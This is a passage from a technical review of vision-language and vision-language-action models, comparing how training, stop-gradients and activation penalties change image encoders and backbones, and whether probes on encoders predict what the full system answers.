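*FineViT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 84.1% for a 400-million-weight version of SigLIP 2, far above the roughly 50% in the probes. This gap doesn't show that training ruined the encoder, because the tests differ. The published score comes from a zero-shot test, which compares a single summary vector for the image with text vectors for the category names, while the probes used different vectors and a different classifier.

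Song and colleagues did test the untouched encoder another way. They froze each encoder, attached it to a fresh 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, trained the new system on 737,000 examples and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks. The system scored 52.4 with the original 400-million-weight SigLIP 2, 54.6 with the SFT-trained encoder and 55.6 with the DPO-trained one. With the DPO-trained encoder, scores rose most on questions about text and charts, from 46.6 to 53.9, and rose from 46.1 to 48.1 on questions that rely mainly on knowledge. Its average was also higher than the 53.9 scored with an untouched SigLIP 2 that had 2.5 times as many weights.

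This suggests that training an encoder with one language model makes it more useful to another. However, Song and colleagues kept the first projector layer that had trained with each encoder and added one new layer. They chose this arrangement after an experiment in which the DPO-trained encoder scored 54.6 with its old layer and 52.4 with an entirely new projector. The lower score exactly matches the untouched encoder's average, and the four category scores behind it match too, so it may be the untouched baseline under the wrong label. If the label is right, the trained encoder was no better than the original without its old projector layer, and the gain came from the two together.

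The advantage also shrinks if the new system trains its encoder further. The average score was then 54.5 with the original encoder and 55.2 with the DPO-trained one. A developer who plans to train the encoder anyway therefore gains little by starting with one already trained with another language model.

### Where the original encoder did better

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath et al., 2025) directly compares the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision 7B with the original version of that encoder. LLaVA-OneVision is an open model whose developers trained its encoder, SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP 2), as part of the whole system. The paper's six tests, on which higher scores are better, concern where things are in an image and which parts of different images correspond.

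| Test | Original SigLIP | Trained encoder and projector | Best values inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an object after five examples (Pascal-5i) | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Marking an object that several images share (MSRC) | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Marking a named category (ImageNet-S) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Marking an object from a description (RefCOCO) | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
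| Matching points between photographs (SPair-71K) | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
| Following an object through a video (DAVIS) | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The original encoder beat the trained one on all six tests, by 2.1 to 8.0 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained encoder captures less visual information. But the trained encoder's weights had changed and its features had also passed through the projector, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Testing the trained encoder's output before the projector would show how much each change contributed.

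A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing. Only the Pascal-5i test trains a classifier. The others rely on clustering, dot products or nearest neighbours, which can fail when training only stretches the coordinates, as in the worked example with two items.

The last column of the table suggests that something like this happened. Liu and colleagues tested the *values*, which every attention layer of the language model computes along with queries and keys. Values are the content that later words receive from each image position. The image comes before the question, and the model processes its input strictly from left to right, so the question can't affect these values. Everything they contain about the particular picture must have come through the projector.

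But the best values beat the projector's output on all six tests and the original SigLIP on three. The language model can combine patches and apply what it learned in training, but it can't restore picture details that the projector has discarded. So at least some of the information that seemed to be missing must have been in the projector's output, in a form that these tests couldn't detect. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 112 sets of values (four in each of 28 layers). The original encoder still did better on the first three tests, so a real loss remains plausible there.

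Some of the information in these values never reaches the chatbot's answer. Liu and colleagues used 234 questions that ask which of two pictures has the same art style as a third. The chatbot answered 53.8% correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance. Comparing the pictures' average values by cosine similarity gave the right answer about 81% of the time. On 33.3% of all the questions, this comparison was right and the chatbot was wrong. Random guessing would have been right on half of the chatbot's errors, or about 23% of the questions, which is well below 33.3%. That share was 18.5% for questions about visual similarity and 7.5% for questions about matching points. A wrong answer from the chatbot is therefore weak evidence that training removed information from the encoder.

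### How both results can hold

Suppose an encoder originally scores 60 on a probe, and SFT lowers its score to 50 while DPO lowers it only to 52. The DPO encoder would then outscore the SFT encoder, as Song and colleagues found, and the original would outscore both, as Liu and colleagues found. These numbers are invented, but the reported ImageNet results don't rule out this pattern.

The two groups also measured different abilities. An ImageNet probe tests whether features reveal what a photograph mainly shows, while Liu and colleagues' tests need features that encode locations and parts. Song and colleagues compared trained encoders with the untouched one by measuring how well a new language model could answer questions using each encoder's output. An encoder might get worse at matching points between photographs but better at supporting question answering, because training with a language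 model rewards features that help produce the right words. Features that capture text in images are a likely example, and Song and colleagues saw the largest gain on such text.

The training recipe probably does not explain the disagreement, since Song and colleagues built their models with LLaVA-OneVision's own code. But the encoders are from different generations. According to Zhao and colleagues, SigLIP 2's developers added training objectives that force the encoder to retain local features. Results for the older SigLIP may therefore not apply to SigLIP 2, even on the same six tests.

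### Does it pay to train the encoder?

Developers usually decide whether to train or freeze the encoder by the performance of the whole system, and they don't agree. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Qwen2VL*, froze a SigLIP encoder throughout to save computing power, although they cite evidence that training it can improve visual understanding. *EmbeddingGemma 2*, which describes Google's model for turning text, images, audio and video into vectors for search, compares training the encoder with freezing it. So does *CoVFT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using a CLIP encoder attached to two sizes of the language model Vicuna. Song and colleagues make a similar comparison for the unmodified SigLIP 2.

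| System | Average, encoder frozen | Average, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| *EmbeddingGemma 2*, intermediate version | 48.18 | 52.27 |
| SigLIP 2 with Qwen2.5 1.5B (Song and colleagues) | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| CLIP with Vicuna 7B (Zhou and colleagues) | 58.93 | 59.29 |
| CLIP with Vicuna 13B (Zhou and colleagues) | 61.43 | 61.30 |

The three groups used different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row. Training the encoder improved EmbeddingGemma 2's scores by 5.8 points on images, 4.0 on video and 1.7 on visual documents such as slides and charts. It made almost no difference to the average score in Zhou and colleagues' systems.

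Their averages are nearly equal because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. With the 7-billion-weight model, training the encoder raised scores on six of the twelve benchmarks and lowered them on the other six. The score for reading text in photographs rose by 1.2 points, while the score for answering school science questions fell by 1.6. With the 13-billion-weight model, the score for reading text again rose by 1.2 points, but the score for questions about objects in everyday photographs fell by about 1 point, after rising by about 2 with the smaller model.

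Training the encoder also improved text reading in the other comparisons. In Song and colleagues' systems, it raised the score for text and charts from 46.6 to 51.1, but the score for knowledge questions only from 46.1 to 46.9. Zhao and colleagues found that a frozen encoder was good enough for general questions, and that training it helped most with reading charts and locating objects from a description.

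The training data probably explains much of the difference between this result and Liu and colleagues' finding that a trained encoder did worse at marking objects. Before their final comparisons, Zhao and colleagues trained their encoder with a language model on a dataset with more than 450 million captions and text labels for regions of images. A system built on the encoder then scored 90.8 instead of 72.1 on a counting benchmark, and 83.7 instead of 72.9 on locating described objects. The experiment added a language model, new data and higher image resolution together, so it can't show which mattered most. It does show that an encoder can be trained with a language model without losing information about local detail.

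Zhou and colleagues tested the influence of the questions more directly. They trained two systems on identical images, one to locate objects and the other to write captions. The distance between the two encoders grew steadily during training, most in the deeper layers. They argue that when one encoder has to serve both kinds of task, the gradients pull its weights in conflicting directions, which would explain why full training helps on some benchmarks and hurts on others.

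Their remedy is to let the encoder take the question into account. In the second half of its layers, four parallel subnetworks process the image, and the text of the question influences how much each one contributes. With the 7-billion-weight model, this raised the average to 61.08 and beat the frozen encoder on all twelve benchmarks. This design also makes the encoder harder to study alone, because its output for the same photograph now depends on the question. Anyone who probes the encoder has to choose a question first, and a result for one question may not hold for another.

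### Probing the published encoder in place of the deployed one

Probe results for published encoders may carry over to some of the encoders with the same names in a product but not to others. EmbeddingGemma 2's audio encoder is bit-for-bit identical to the one in two Gemma 4 models, and Google kept it frozen. A probe fitted on the output of Gemma 4's audio encoder should therefore work equally well on EmbeddingGemma 2's, if both systems prepare the sound in the same way.

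The vision encoder came from Gemma 4, but Google trained it further in two stages and then averaged the weights of two checkpoints from the second stage. Google also trained compressed versions of the model for small devices, which changed the encoder again. Findings about Gemma 4's vision encoder therefore may not hold for any of these later versions.

Even when a developer freezes the encoder, results for the published version are only certain to hold up to the encoder's output. Open-Qwen2VL, for example, combines the published SigLIP encoder with a new projector. A property that a probe can read easily before the projector may be hard to read after it, or missing.

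If the developer has trained the encoder further, studying the published version can lead someone to underestimate or overestimate what the chatbot can do. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot could read the names on badges in a crowd photograph. The published encoder may do this poorly while the deployed one, after training on documents and signs, does it well, so the auditor would underestimate a privacy risk. An auditor checking whether the chatbot can tell exactly where one object ends and another begins might overestimate that ability, because the original SigLIP was better at marking objects than the trained encoder and projector in LLaVA-OneVision.

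The size of the language model, the final-stage training method and the kind of question in the training data each produced measurable differences between encoders that began with the same weights. Results from one product therefore cannot safely be substituted for results from another, even if both started with the same encoder.

When the product's weights are public, the auditor can easily check whether the encoder has changed by extracting it from the product and comparing its weights with the published file. If they differ, the auditor can use the same labelled images to fit a new probe on the published encoder's output, the deployed encoder's output and the projector's output. Comparing the probe results for the two encoders shows what training did to the encoder, and comparing those for the deployed encoder and the projector shows what the projector did.

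Chatbots often have instructions that come before the user's image, and text in that position can change how the language model represents the picture. When Liu and colleagues placed a sentence before each image saying it showed a highway at night, the score for marking objects in such scenes rose from 63.4 to 68.2. An unrelated sentence about croissants and tea lowered the score slightly. An auditor should therefore take measurements inside the language model with the product's actual instructions in place.

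If the weights are secret, the auditor can ask the developer whether the encoder was frozen and, if not, at which stages it was trained and on what data. If the developer doesn't answer, the auditor should report the result as a finding about the published encoder only.

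## Does blocking the training signal between parts keep the upstream part intact?

Vision-language-action models, which control robots and cars, provide a more direct test of blocking the downstream training signal than comparisons between frozen and trained image encoders, because freezing an encoder removes every training signal. In these systems, a vision-language model called the *backbone* processes camera images and an instruction, and an action expert turns the backbone's activations into movements. Several groups have trained the same system with and without a stop-gradient, which blocks the action expert's training signal from reaching the backbone. Even with the stop-gradient, the backbone still changes a good deal because developers keep training it in other ways.

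### Where the stop-gradient goes

Driess and colleagues call their method *knowledge insulation*. The backbone and the action expert run side by side, layer by layer, and interact only in the attention layers. Each computes queries, keys and values from its own activations. A mask prevents the backbone from attending to the expert, so information flows only from the backbone to the expert. For a position in the expert with query q, the layer computes a score for every backbone key k and every expert key k′:

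q · sg(k) and q · k′.

A softmax turns all these scores into positive weights p and p′ that add up to 1, and the position receives

Σ p · sg(v) + Σ p′ · v′,

where v and v′ are the matching values and sg is the stop-gradient. The training signal could reach the backbone through either its keys or its values, so both need one.

The expert learns by *flow matching*. Training blends a recorded sequence of movements a with random noise ε to get ta + (1 − t)ε, where t is between 0 and 1. Given this blend, the expert learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movements. To control the robot, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for a few steps. With the stop-gradient in place, the flow-matching loss changes only the expert's weights.

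The backbone learns from other losses. It is trained to predict the same recorded movements, encoded as tokens, and also trains on image captions, questions about images and plans for robot tasks. The action tokens serve only to make the backbone represent what matters for movement, and the finished robot doesn't need them. A mask hides them from the expert, which could otherwise copy the movements from them. Driess and colleagues consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions, so they intended the insulated backbone to change during training.

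They introduced the method because an earlier model, π0, often ignored its instructions. For example, when told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash. They attributed this to the untrained expert's gradients. Their insulated model followed instructions better, and π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well. But on some tasks, a model without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well if its training included ordinary vision-language data, so that data may explain part of the improvement.

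Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, suggests why the expert's gradients might do damage. Singh split the gradient at one layer of a 3-billion-weight vision-language model into independent directions and ranked them by strength. The top 20 directions held over 92% of the action gradient's squared size, but only about 38% for the gradient from questions about images, so action training pushes hard in a few directions. When Singh trained all the weights on actions without protection, the loss on unseen visual questions doubled within 300 steps. The concentrated gradient is a plausible cause, though finding both in the same model doesn't prove it.

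### Switching the gradient and the action tokens separately

Driess and colleagues changed two things at once by blocking the expert's gradient and training the backbone on action tokens. Hancock and colleagues varied these separately in four versions of a driving model with a 2-billion-weight backbone, either blocking the expert's gradient or allowing it through, and training with or without action tokens. The tokens and the expert's targets encoded the same future path of the car. All four versions also learned to answer visual questions and explain driving decisions. In the version with the gradient blocked and no action tokens, no loss taught the backbone to predict the path.

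The first tests were *open-loop*, meaning they compared the model's predicted path with the path the recorded car took. Without action tokens, allowing the gradient to pass reduced the average error by about 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on unusual ones. With action tokens, blocking the gradient made little difference, though it slightly reduced the error on ordinary scenes.

In *closed-loop* tests, the model drives a simulated car, so an early mistake changes what it encounters next. The table gives route progress (how far the car gets along its route), with the rate of at-fault collisions in brackets. Hancock and colleagues also tried giving either the backbone or the expert a head start of 100,000 training steps.

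| Training order | Tokens, gradient blocked | Tokens, gradient allowed | No tokens, gradient blocked | No tokens, gradient allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the start | 0.600 (8.7%) | 0.703 (9.0%) | 0.425 (18.7%) | 0.601 (12.7%) |
| Backbone first | 0.648 (7.6%) | 0.646 (11.7%) | 0.555 (14.1%) | 0.587 (10.6%) |
| Expert first | 0.597 (6.1%) | 0.625 (9.7%) | 0.538 (18.2%) | 0.604 (13.9%) |

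When both parts trained from the start, the gradient raised route progress by 17% with tokens and by 41% without them. The gradient or the tokens alone gave progress of about 0.60, so each can partly replace the other, but using both gave better results. This benefit had not appeared in the open-loop tests.

The gradient didn't help in every case. When the backbone trained first with tokens, allowing the gradient left progress unchanged but raised at-fault collisions from 7.6% to 11.7%. The cars covered almost the same distance in both cases, so extra driving can't explain the increase.

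Hancock and colleagues repeated the experiment with two robot-arm models in simulation, training both parts from the start. In their reimplementation of π0.5, a successor to π0, letting the gradient through raised average task progress from 19.5% to 30.7% with action tokens and from 10.3% to 32.9% without them. In the other model, MolmoAct2, progress rose from 22.0% to 24.3% with tokens and from 14.5% to 36.5% without. Unlike in driving, both models did best with the gradient alone, so adding action tokens to the gradient doesn't always help.

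If the stop-gradient preserved the backbone's abilities, the insulated driving models should have explained their decisions better. A separate model graded the explanations against reference answers. With tokens and both parts trained from the start, the pass rates on ordinary scenes were nearly equal, at 64.7% with the gradient blocked and 64.9% without blocking. Without tokens, the insulated model did worse, at 56.6% against 63.5%. It did slightly better when either part began training before the other. Training on visual questions may already have preserved most of the backbone's abilities, and explanations of traffic scenes test only a small part of them.

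Hancock and colleagues did only one training run per condition because each run took so much compute, about 15,000 GPU-hours for driving, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. *FineART*, from another group, reports the opposite result. A version of π0.5 trained with a stop-gradient scored higher on average across six robot tasks, 72.6 against 67.6, and did better on five of them. That experiment began with a released π0.5 model instead of a new expert, so the starting point may matter as much as the stop-gradient.

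### The backbone's own losses can damage it too

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, studied OpenVLA, a robot model without a separate action expert. It predicts movements as tokens, so it learns from the same kind of loss that knowledge insulation keeps. A stop-gradient in front of an expert could not have prevented any damage they found.

One test of OpenVLA's visual knowledge required it to use a simulated arm to put a carrot on the board that showed a named sign, shape or colour. The vision-language model from which OpenVLA was built had to say where the right board was. The original model succeeded 62% of the time on public information signs and OpenVLA 24%. On weather icons, the rates were 62% and 32%. On colours, both scored 69%, perhaps because robot training data often requires telling colours apart.

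But the original model only had to answer in words, while OpenVLA had to move the carrot. OpenVLA might still represent a "no dogs" sign and fail to act on it. Linear probes suggest a milder loss, at least for everyday objects. When Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA further on 1,400 demonstrations, a probe's accuracy on photographs from 100 categories fell from 79.9% to 77.5%. This comparison covers only the extra fine-tuning, so the original robot training could have done more damage.

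Kachaev and colleagues also tried to locate the damage. During fine-tuning, they added a loss that kept OpenVLA's visual activations close to those of a frozen vision model. This improved robot performance more when they applied it to the middle layers of the language model than to the image encoder. They infer that most of the damage occurs in the middle and later layers, where the model combines images with text. This evidence is indirect, since the loss can help most at a different place from where the damage began. Comparing each layer's activations before and after training would be a better test.

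### Letting the gradient through but limiting the change

A developer can also let the expert's gradient reach the backbone and penalise changes to the backbone. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, ran a frozen copy of the original backbone on the same inputs. They penalised the squared difference between the copy's activations and the trained backbone's activations for images and text at every layer. They also trained the backbone to name the direction the robot should move.

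Ordinary fine-tuning cut the backbone's accuracy on a visual reasoning test by 94% within 10,000 steps. With both additions, the backbone kept about 65% of its original accuracy. The robot's success rate also rose from 61.0% to 71.9% on a benchmark that rewords instructions, replaces objects or swaps their positions, and the penalty alone raised it to 68.1%. Linear probes could read the direction of movement more easily from the resulting backbone.

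Dalal and colleagues also built their own version of knowledge insulation, which scored only 48.5% on the same benchmark. Their version also added action tokens and questions about web images, so the score isn't good evidence against the stop-gradient. They suspect the web questions competed with the robot task.

Unlike a stop-gradient, a penalty on activations directly discourages the backbone from rotating or stretching its coordinates, which is useful for someone who wants to reuse an old probe. But the penalty only limits the change, so the probe still needs testing.

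Singh's method preserves less of the information a probe uses. It records the mean and variance of every coordinate in each layer before robot training. During training, it calculates the gradient that would restore them and removes any part of the action gradient that opposes it. This removed only 0.62% of the action gradient's squared size, and accuracy on a visual question test stayed at about 60%. But a linear probe also depends on the relationships between coordinates, which can change even if each coordinate's mean and variance stay the same.

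### What a stop-gradient makes easier to study

With a stop-gradient, the backbone's final weights depend on its own data and losses. Repeating the backbone's training without the expert, on the same data in the same order, should produce the same backbone. The expert can still affect the backbone indirectly. For example, some training code shrinks all the gradients together when their combined size is too large, so a large gradient in the expert can reduce the backbone's update. Developers may also choose which saved version of the backbone to release based on how well the robot performs.

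An insulated backbone is unlikely to have adapted to a particular expert. But it differs from the published vision-language model that training started from, so findings about that model may not hold for it.

The expert, by contrast, still adapts to the backbone, because it learns to produce movements from the backbone's keys and values. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows how much a robot's behaviour can depend on the expert. The researchers recorded the expert's activations in π0.5 during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. When the two tasks called for clearly different movements, the robot's movements matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time.

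Grant and colleagues then inserted the recorded activations while running a physical arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. Without the inserted activations, it went to the new one. In a smaller model, SmolVLA, inserting activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while inserting them into the backbone mostly made it stall. They conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the expert encodes the movement in terms of fixed positions. Someone who studied only the backbone could correctly identify the robot's goal and still fail to predict that it would reach for an empty spot.

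Grant and colleagues use this to dispute Suning Huang and colleagues, who attribute similar failures in a fine-tuned π0.5 to changes in its visual encoder. Grant and colleagues attribute the failures to the action pathway, because probes could still identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. However, identifying the instruction type doesn't rule out a change in how the model represents an object's position.

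Making the backbone easier to study may reduce performance somewhat. In Hancock and colleagues' driving tests, the best of the insulated models, which trained its backbone first with action tokens, made 8% less progress than the best model overall. It also had slightly fewer at-fault collisions, so some developers might accept the reduced progress. The performance loss was larger in the robot-arm tests, but those tests didn't include a matched version in which the backbone trained first.

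Freezing the backbone would let an auditor study exactly the published weights, but the system usually performs worse. Freezing failed completely in Driess and colleagues' tests. Dalal and colleagues' frozen version did better, succeeding on 85% to 90% of familiar tasks, compared with 89% to 100% when the backbone was trained too. When they changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting or layout, the frozen version succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the trained version.

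A customer's later fine-tuning can also undo the separation. *FineART* had to add knowledge insulation to a public implementation of π0.5 that didn't support it. An auditor who relies on a stop-gradient therefore needs to check that it stayed in place throughout training, including any fine-tuning after release.

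## If an encoder contains information, does the rest of the system use it?

Protecting an encoder during training can preserve what it represents, but the system's answer still depends on how the language model uses that information. On Liu and colleagues' art-style questions, for example, a chatbot's internal activations often indicated the right picture when its answer was wrong. Text-only models can show a similar mismatch after post-training. Language models also sometimes do well using information that a test of the encoder failed to find.

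### The encoder alone against the full system

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested four image encoders on their own and inside vision-language models. They report that the models' developers had trained only the projector, so each encoder kept its published weights and any loss had to happen after the encoder.

Fu and colleagues answered each question in two ways. The direct readout used only the encoder's output. For example, one task marks a point in a photograph and asks which of four lettered points in a second photograph matches it. The readout chose the point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to the marked point's. For questions about depth, they trained an extra network that used the encoder's output to estimate distances. The full system received the pictures and a question in words, and Fu and colleagues also tested it with a blank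 image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

| Task | Encoder's output alone | Full system | Full system, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching points in two views of one scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching points on two objects of one kind | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
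| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Guessing would score 50% on depth and art style and 25% on the three tasks that match points or parts. On two of those, the full system did worse with the pictures than with a blank image. The other encoders showed the same drop. With CLIP, accuracy on depth fell from 85.2% to 62.3%, close to the 61.8% scored with a blank image.

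DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the system built on it was never the best of the four. So a developer can't choose an encoder from its readout scores alone.

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop. The first was that the projector or the language model destroys the information, but the researchers' readouts worked about as well on activations after the projector and through most of the language model. The second was that the wording of the questions caused the drop, but adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuning them on 1,000 examples barely helped. The third was that the language model uses the information poorly. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector.

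Tuning the language model also reduced its bias towards certain answer letters. In the task of matching points between two views of a scene, 49% of the original system's answers would have had to change to another letter to match how often each letter was correct. This share fell to 12% after tuning the language model and 36% after tuning the projector, but was 50% after tuning the encoder.

The encoder had one advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave the readout the locations of the marked points, whereas the chatbot had to find them in the picture. Before tuning, none of the language model's attention layers consistently picked out those points. *DepthLM* also identifies locating the right pixel as a bottleneck in estimating distance, along with differences between cameras. After its developers addressed both, ordinary fine-tuning on text answers made their models more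 than twice as accurate as most advanced vision-language models. The gap on depth therefore isn't inherent in joining an encoder to a language model.

Fu and colleagues found similar drops in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so measuring the gap in a current product requires new tests.

### Blurring what the question asks about

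A researcher can also damage the relevant part of a picture and check whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region that a question asked about and measured

KL( p(next token | image, question) ‖ p(next token | blurred image, question) ),

which is close to zero when the blur barely affects the model's probabilities for the start of its answer. From a pool of 200 images, Zhang selected the 83 for which this value was below 0.05 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang then trained linear probes on the encoders of six vision-language models, including that one, to tell the blurred images from the originals. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of the images.

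Zhang chose images to which Qwen3-VL barely responded, so that model's 2% rate was almost guaranteed. The experiment shows that the gap exists but does not measure how common it is. The low rates in the other five models are a little more informative because Zhang did not use their responses to select the images, although different models tend to be insensitive to the same images.

The probes also detected only the blur, not the answer. A blurred dog may still be recognisable, in which case the answer shouldn't change. Zhang measures the gap by subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time and still produce a gap of 0.4 to 0.5, so the accuracy and the rate of changed answers are easier to interpret separately.

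Insensitivity to blur isn't a reliable sign of error either. On questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% for the fifth of questions where blur affected the model least and zero for the fifth where blur affected it most. The pattern reversed on a benchmark of visual details that models often confuse, where the error rates were 15% and 25%, respectively.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole images in seven steps, until outlines disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. On average across twelve benchmarks, 32% of answers from a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL model were unchanged, as were 29% from the 7-billion-weight version and 48% from a LLaVA model.

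On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. About half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. The researchers conclude that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on the blurred detail. The blur test alone doesn't establish this, because a model that used the sharp pictures properly and answered "no" whenever it couldn't make out the object would produce much the same numbers. Its original "no" answers would stay the same at every level of blur and remain about as accurate as before, while overall accuracy would fall to around half.

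### Swapping activations between two pictures

Zhou, Zhang and Wang also intervened inside the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a version edited to change a familiar number, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The model gave the correct number for 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited pictures. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the original number for the edited picture too.

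To find out whether the edited number was available inside the model, they trained small nonlinear probes on ordinary counting photographs. The probes read activations at the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. In about half of the cases where the model answered with the familiar number (62.5% in the larger Qwen model), a probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true number a probability above 50%. In the remaining failures, the true number may never have reached the last position.

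The researchers then ran the smaller model on the original picture, replaced its activations at the last position with those from the edited picture, and let the later layers continue. Before and after the swap, they measured the margin

m = score("three") − score("two"),

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Swapping in the early and middle layers had little effect. The average change in m rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 of 36, almost entirely in that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the end.

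Part of this pattern follows from the method. Swapping the last position in the final layer reproduces the output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is just the difference between the two pictures' margins. The model usually miscounted the edited pictures too, so a change of this size rarely corrected the answer. A swap in an early layer leaves the original ostrich's activations in place at all the image positions, and later attention layers can retrieve information about its two legs from there. The experiment shows at which layer the last position starts to matter for the answer, but it doesn't show that early image activations are unimportant. Zhou and colleagues made these swaps in only one model.

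### When the language model makes up for a weak encoder

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) tests whether a language model can compensate for a deliberately impaired encoder. The test used 567 photographs in which annotators had outlined body parts, such as a cat's ear or a horse's tail. A patch of fur is hard to identify as an ear without the rest of the cat, so the encoder normally uses attention to combine information from across the picture.

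The researchers applied the language model's own output layer to its activations at each patch, and checked how highly the name of the part ranked in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of V tokens, a name in position k scores

1 − log k / log V.

First place scores 1, and tenth place in a vocabulary of 32,000 scores about 0.78. LLaVA 13B, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the kind of animal, counting people as one kind.

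Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the body part's patches and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference to the score, but blocking it in both the encoder and the language model caused a large drop. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the score started low but rose through the language model's layers, ending much closer to normal than to the score with both blocked. An auditor who tested only the impaired encoder would have found a weakness that the full system mostly overcame.

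LLaVA 13B made up completely for blocked attention in the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers, but smaller models didn't. Even LLaVA 13B recovered less as the researchers blocked attention in the last 12 and then the last 18 layers. They attribute the remaining loss to simple visual features that the first six layers compute. But blocking attention in those six layers as well made almost no further difference, which suggests that the loss comes more from the middle of the encoder.

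The surrounding patches still represented the rest of the cat, and the language model could combine them with the isolated ear, so it didn't restore information that was missing from the whole picture. The experiment measured whether the model could name a part at the right patch, not whether it answered questions correctly.

The choice of readout can make even an unimpaired encoder look weak. Takishita and colleagues found that CLIP's image encoder, when read through the text encoder it was originally trained with, identified body parts much worse than LLaVA did. They suspect the text encoder is poor at reading body-part information, since LLaVA's language model could read it from the same image encoder.

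### Errors in both directions

A probe on the encoder can therefore overstate or understate what the system can do. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) found mismatches in both directions in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using simple diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. Probes on single patches of the encoder's output did little better than chance on the properties of arrows, but the model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A single patch may not show which two shapes an arrow connects, but the language model can combine several patches.

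The result for the arrow's direction was the opposite. Probes inside the language model could decode it, but the model answered only 53.9% of questions about direction correctly, barely better than chance. An auditor would have underestimated the system on colour by relying on the encoder probe and overestimated it on direction by relying on the later probe.

Comparing a probe's results with the system's answers exposes such mismatches, but agreement between them doesn't prove that the system uses the encoder's information. With DINOv2, Fu and colleagues' system chose the closer object 59.7% of the time without any picture, so some of its correct answers probably didn't depend on the encoder's depth information. A causal test changes the representation and checks whether the answer changes. Yoshida and colleagues corrupted the activations on which their probes were most accurate and found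 that the model relied on them for some properties of the diagrams but not all.

The result can depend heavily on which activations the researcher changes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports activation swaps in nine models on questions where the picture conflicts with common expectations. Replacing the activations at every position in one layer changed 60% to 84% of answers from what the picture showed to the commonly expected answer. Replacing only those at image positions produced most of this effect, while replacing only those at text positions changed at most 2% of answers. A text-only swap would therefore have wrongly suggested that the image activations did not matter.

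Testing only the image positions that show the object may not be enough either. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with two coloured squares side by side. Replacing the patches that contained a square didn't reliably change the model's answer about which was on the left, but replacing the whole strip of the picture around the square did. The route the information takes also varies with the question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), information about relations between objects passed from the image positions to the words of the question and then to the last position. Recognising an object didn't require the step through the question's words.

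The replacement activations also have to come from a suitable picture. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) studied wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. In 68% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, the right answer ranked first at some middle layer. Replacing activations in those layers corrected 0 of 50 answers in one model, 0 of 44 in another and at most 1 of 50 in a third. Zhang concludes that the models had encoded the right answer but that it didn't affect the output.

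Neither part of that conclusion is secure. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favoured "yes" at least 95% of the time, but when it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured "no" less than 5% of the time. The middle layers may therefore favour "yes" whatever the picture shows. Zhang also took each replacement from a picture with the opposite correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, that opposite is the wrong answer the model was already giving, so the swap was unlikely to correct the error even if the model used those activations.

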